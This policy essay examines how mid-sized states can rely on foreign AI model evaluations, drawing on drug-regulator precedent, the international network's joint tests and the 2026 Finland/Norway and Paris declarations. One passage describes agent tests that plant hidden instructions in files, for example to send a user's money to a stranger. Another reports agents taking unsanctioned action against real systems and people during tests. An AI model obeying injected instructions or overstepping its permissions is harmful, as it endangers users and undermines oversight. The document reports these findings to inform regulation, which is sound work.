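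If all three are true, most states should use the results of a few good testing teams and put their own effort into protection at home.

The second premise is the easiest to support. If 20 states each ran a team, they would pay 20 × €6.8 million = €136 million a year for largely the same answers. If three teams did the testing and every state paid three people €120,000 each to read the results, the total would be 3 × €6.8 million + 20 × €0.36 million = €27.6 million a year, about a fifth as much. A single team would cost even less, but there would be no other team to catch its mistakes.

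States can only partly rely on evaluations done elsewhere. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a test in which an open model from Meta did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Similarly, safeguards that work in English may fail in Swahili. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) also points out that people use models through products. A hospital's triage tool, for example, may have access to patient records that the testers' version lacked.

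These differences matter less for the most serious risks, since an attacker can write to a model in English and break into a network from another continent. So a state can most safely rely on tests done elsewhere for cyberattack and weapons risks, which are also the hardest tests to run. It has more reason to check for itself how a chatbot treats people who write in local languages, which requires native speakers more than rare specialists.

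### How medicines regulators rely on each other

Drug regulation is the best precedent, because evaluating a new drug also takes scarce experts and the drug works in much the same way everywhere. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products*, defines reliance as giving significant weight to another authority's assessment while remaining responsible for the decision. Recognition goes further, with a regulator accepting another's decision as its own.

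Two of the conditions in the guidance are relevant to AI. A regulator that relies on a foreign assessment must be competent enough to judge whether the assessment fits its own circumstances. It must also establish that the product on its market is the same as the one the other regulator assessed.

WHO also runs its own assessments, called prequalification. It began with vaccines in 1987 and added medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in 2001. A manufacturer applies, experts review its data and inspect its factories, and WHO lists the products that pass. The list is not a licence, but UN agencies use it to decide what to buy, so manufacturers have a strong reason to apply. Under a related procedure, WHO gives national regulators its full reports, with the manufacturer's consent, and they aim to decide within 90 days whether to license the product.

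Relying on foreign evaluations can save a smaller regulator time. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority aims to complete a full review of a new medicine in 270 working days. If at least two of the foreign agencies it trusts most have already approved the medicine, it aims to finish in 60, about ten months sooner. These targets exclude the time a company takes to answer questions.

WHO prequalified the first Ebola vaccine on 12 November 2019, a day after the EU licensed it. By mid-February 2020, Burundi, Ghana, Zambia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had licensed it too. Emergencies speed up any regulator, so reliance on earlier evaluations was not the only reason for the speed. The four countries also still had work to do at home, because clinics have to store this vaccine at −60°C or colder and a European assessor can't tell whether a clinic in rural Zambia has the freezers.

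### Why AI is harder

Drug companies must give regulators their data to get a medicine approved for sale. Most countries have no such rule for AI models, so developers largely decide who tests them and for how long. In May 2026, Singapore had good testers but no access to Claude Mythos. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key companies have committed to letting in outside evaluators. But as the title implies, access does not guarantee results that anyone else can use.

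Models also change much faster than medicines. A regulator that started a 90-day review of Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it on 7 April would have finished on 6 July. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5, and had had to suspend it for a time. The condition that the product be the same is also hard to meet, because a developer can change a model's instructions, tools or safeguards without changing its name.

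Testers have not agreed on standards either. In the 2024 test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same set of school maths problems. Singapore first scored the model at 89.9 percent, while the other two scored it at 94.8 and 96.4. After the three teams compared their code, they traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how the software read the answers, and Singapore's score rose to 96.2. On a reading test the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, mainly because the Americans had put more work into their instructions to the model. Neither score is wrong, but a ministry that saw only one of them could easily misjudge the model.

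Governments that test models may also keep the results to themselves, and a foreign regulator would find it hard to give significant weight to a test it has never seen. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 without disclosing the document or the measures, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, even after reaching an agreement in a freedom of information lawsuit.

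### What the international network does

AI's closest equivalent to WHO's programme is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The institute coordinates the network in 2026.

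The network had run three joint tests by mid-2025:

| Published | Subject | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open model on maths, reading and 14 languages | The US, UK and Singapore ran the tests |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Every member except the US |
| July 2025 | AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools | Every member except the US |

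*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the participants in the second test. The third test had two parts. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

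For the fraud and leak part, the teams tested two models on 158 tasks, written in English and translated into eight other languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Some tasks directly asked for something harmful. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions, for instance to send the user's money to a stranger. Two other AI models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people checked the verdicts. The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, which is good evidence that a state with a small budget can contribute to such evaluations.

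The exercise would be of little help to a ministry deciding whether to buy one of these products. Seah and colleagues call the two models "Model A" and "Model B" and write that the aim was to learn how to test agents and that results were not the main focus. WHO's list names products, whereas the network's joint tests so far mostly improve methods.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026), the network's first joint guidance, has a similar limit. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can grade. It doesn't cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, or studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, although these tests matter most for weapons and cyberattacks. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, which a state relying on evaluations done elsewhere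 needs to know. The network's members plan to work on agents next.

Membership could also give states access to sensitive findings. Canada's institute argues in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should publish as much as they safely can but share sensitive findings, such as ways around a model's safeguards, only with trusted bodies. Its examples of trusted bodies include the network's members. Brazil, Chile, Egypt and Nigeria do not belong to the network, so under this approach they might see only the public version.

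Members also have their own interests. The American institute, part of the standards agency NIST, said in February that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST (2026)). All national bodies do this to some extent, including drug regulators. But a state that relies on evaluations done elsewhere would be wise to read results from at least two countries, especially for models developed in one of them.

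Individual members also publish their own findings, which can be more useful than the joint tests. In July 2026, Britain's institute reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its tests. Schwab and colleagues report nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A cybersecurity agency in any country could read that account and ask whether its government's ministries let AI agents act freely on live networks.

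### The September call and the Paris declaration

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement that asked for something closer to the medicines system. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access.
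- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation".
- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

The other signatories were leaders or ministers from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. That makes 20 states, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 a day later. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

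The second request would help a relying state most, because it treats evaluation as something countries without testers should be able to get from others. The first depends on governments more than its wording suggests, because a company can promise to test its own models, but only a law can make testing mandatory for its rivals. Signing was also much easier than passing laws. Kenya's president signed a few weeks before a Senate committee rejected the country's AI bill.

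Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced a declaration with companies among the signatories. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on the need for predictable rules, rapid progress on transparency and incident reporting, and rigorous evaluation. The full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains three commitments:

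- **Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. The declaration also recognises the network's role in making results comparable and accessible across regions.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose what their models can do and the known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and be able to shut down models under their control. Governments recognise the need for clear rules on liability, including for harm that crosses borders.
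- **Warnings.** The signatories will work on sharing information about serious incidents and on rapid alerts, and governments will offer whistleblowers a confidential channel.

The Dutch government's list of signatories has nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), one of the first reports, listed six states and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. The American treasury secretary joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

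A public repository of results in a standard format would be the most useful thing on offer to a mid-sized state, because ministries in Santiago and London could read the same results. But the declaration provides no deadline, budget or secretariat for the repository and does not specify its contents. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacks teeth. It sets no shared limits on risk, so two governments could read the same test result and reasonably reach opposite decisions. The signatories also have less leverage than WHO's programme, which can offer manufacturers a large group of buyers.

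### Whether to influence the developers or prepare for them

Some critics think mid-sized states should not spend much effort on calls like these. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that such states cannot steer how American and Chinese companies develop models and should stop trying.

One reason is American power. Leicht expects that if a European rule became a real burden, the developer would enlist the US government, and that no American administration would let other countries dictate what it does on AI. A red line agreed at the UN would fail in the same way, because the UN can't do much against a major power's wishes. Another reason is that AI is now too prominent for rules of this kind to work as they used to, when officials wrote them with little political attention and companies had built their systems around them before anyone objected.

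Leicht also thinks the attempts do harm. American opponents of AI safety can present it as a European import, and governments at home suspect that safety advocates would trade away national interests for a global cause. As a result, the advocates lose influence they could use for work that would succeed.

Leicht would have mid-sized states work on three things instead. The first is resilience to misuse, since criminals will see rich countries with weak defences as good targets. The second is the economy. The American government could tax AI companies and help workers who lose their jobs, but in a mid-sized state the revenue would go abroad. The third is stability, because states that feel threatened might start conflicts or use their place in the chip supply chain to halt AI development. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) makes the related argument that mid-sized states can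 compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

Schwab and colleagues accept that mid-sized states acting alone cannot write treaties that bind the developers, but argue that these states can adopt useful rules now without anyone else's consent. Of the 39 absolute bans on AI uses or capabilities in their sample, 27 name no way of detecting a breach, and a legislature could add one. Fewer than a quarter of the duties to assess risk require anyone to send the result to a named authority. Dubai's financial centre closed a gap of this kind in 2026 by adding a certification scheme to its 2023 restrictions. Japan's purchasing rules require checks on generative AI before government bodies release it and again after a major model update.

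The same analysis by Iradukunda that found the European AI Office short of resources describes how states can rely on another body's enforcement as well as its evaluations. A state can record serious incidents using the categories in the EU's code of practice and share the records with the office, which has power over the developers. The drawback is that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda and the methods.

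The two sides disagree most about whether European rules change models. Iradukunda argues that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and that a separate version for each market would cost too much, so people everywhere get the safer model. Leicht doubts that the code adds much to what Californian law already requires, or that it would survive a serious fight with Washington. Nobody can settle this yet, because the AI Office's powers have been enforceable only since August, and its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November were not the burdensome enforcement Leicht has in mind.

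Leicht is probably right that Chile or Kenya cannot change how a model is trained in California. But the argument about wasted effort is addressed to advocacy groups, which have few staff and a reputation to protect, and it applies much less to governments. A prime minister can sign a statement without taking staff from the hospital regulator, and an official who reads test results learns which kinds of misuse to prepare for.

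### What a relying state still needs

A state that relies on evaluations done elsewhere has less work to do, but it still needs at least a few people who can read an evaluation, a named office that receives warnings, and the power to act on them.

Evaluation scores are easy to misread. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If the testers repeated the exercise with similar questions, the score could plausibly fall anywhere from 74 to 89. A second model that scores 87 may therefore be no better, although a minister comparing the two scores would think it was.

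The reader also has to check for missing details, such as how long the testers had and which version of the model they used. The network's guidance warns that testers can badly underestimate a model's abilities if they don't put enough effort into drawing them out. The reader should also find out who paid for the test. In a paper for the network, summarised by UK AISI, France's institute advises evaluators to begin with the decision a test will inform and what result would change it. This is good advice for readers too. A health ministry deciding which systems to update first needs to know what kinds of software a model can break into, and can skip most of the rest.

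A state of five million people could employ five such readers for about €600,000 a year, or €0.12 per resident. This is less than a tenth of the cost of the full testing team.

A state needs a designated office to receive sensitive warnings, because they will not go to a general inbox. A foreign institute that has found a way around a model's safeguards needs to know whom to call and whether that person can keep the warning confidential. The EU requires each member state to name a single point of contact for AI, but that role comes from a law about products, and a warning about cyberattacks would also have to reach the security agency. Outside the EU, the cybersecurity agency is often the best choice, since it already exchanges confidential warnings with its counterparts abroad. The state would need a second contact for biology, because a cybersecurity team will not know which laboratories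 to call.

The office also needs a contact with the authority to give orders. Most of the useful powers are domestic, such as making hospitals and power companies install an update by a fixed date, stopping ministries from using a product, and ordering a bank to disconnect one. Singapore's cybersecurity agency can direct the owners of critical systems, but agencies in many other countries can only advise them.

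Some of this power is easy to acquire. A government can add a clause to its software contracts that lets it suspend an AI product, without penalty, as soon as a testing body it trusts reports a serious flaw. A lawyer can draft the clause, and most countries would not need to pass a law to use it.
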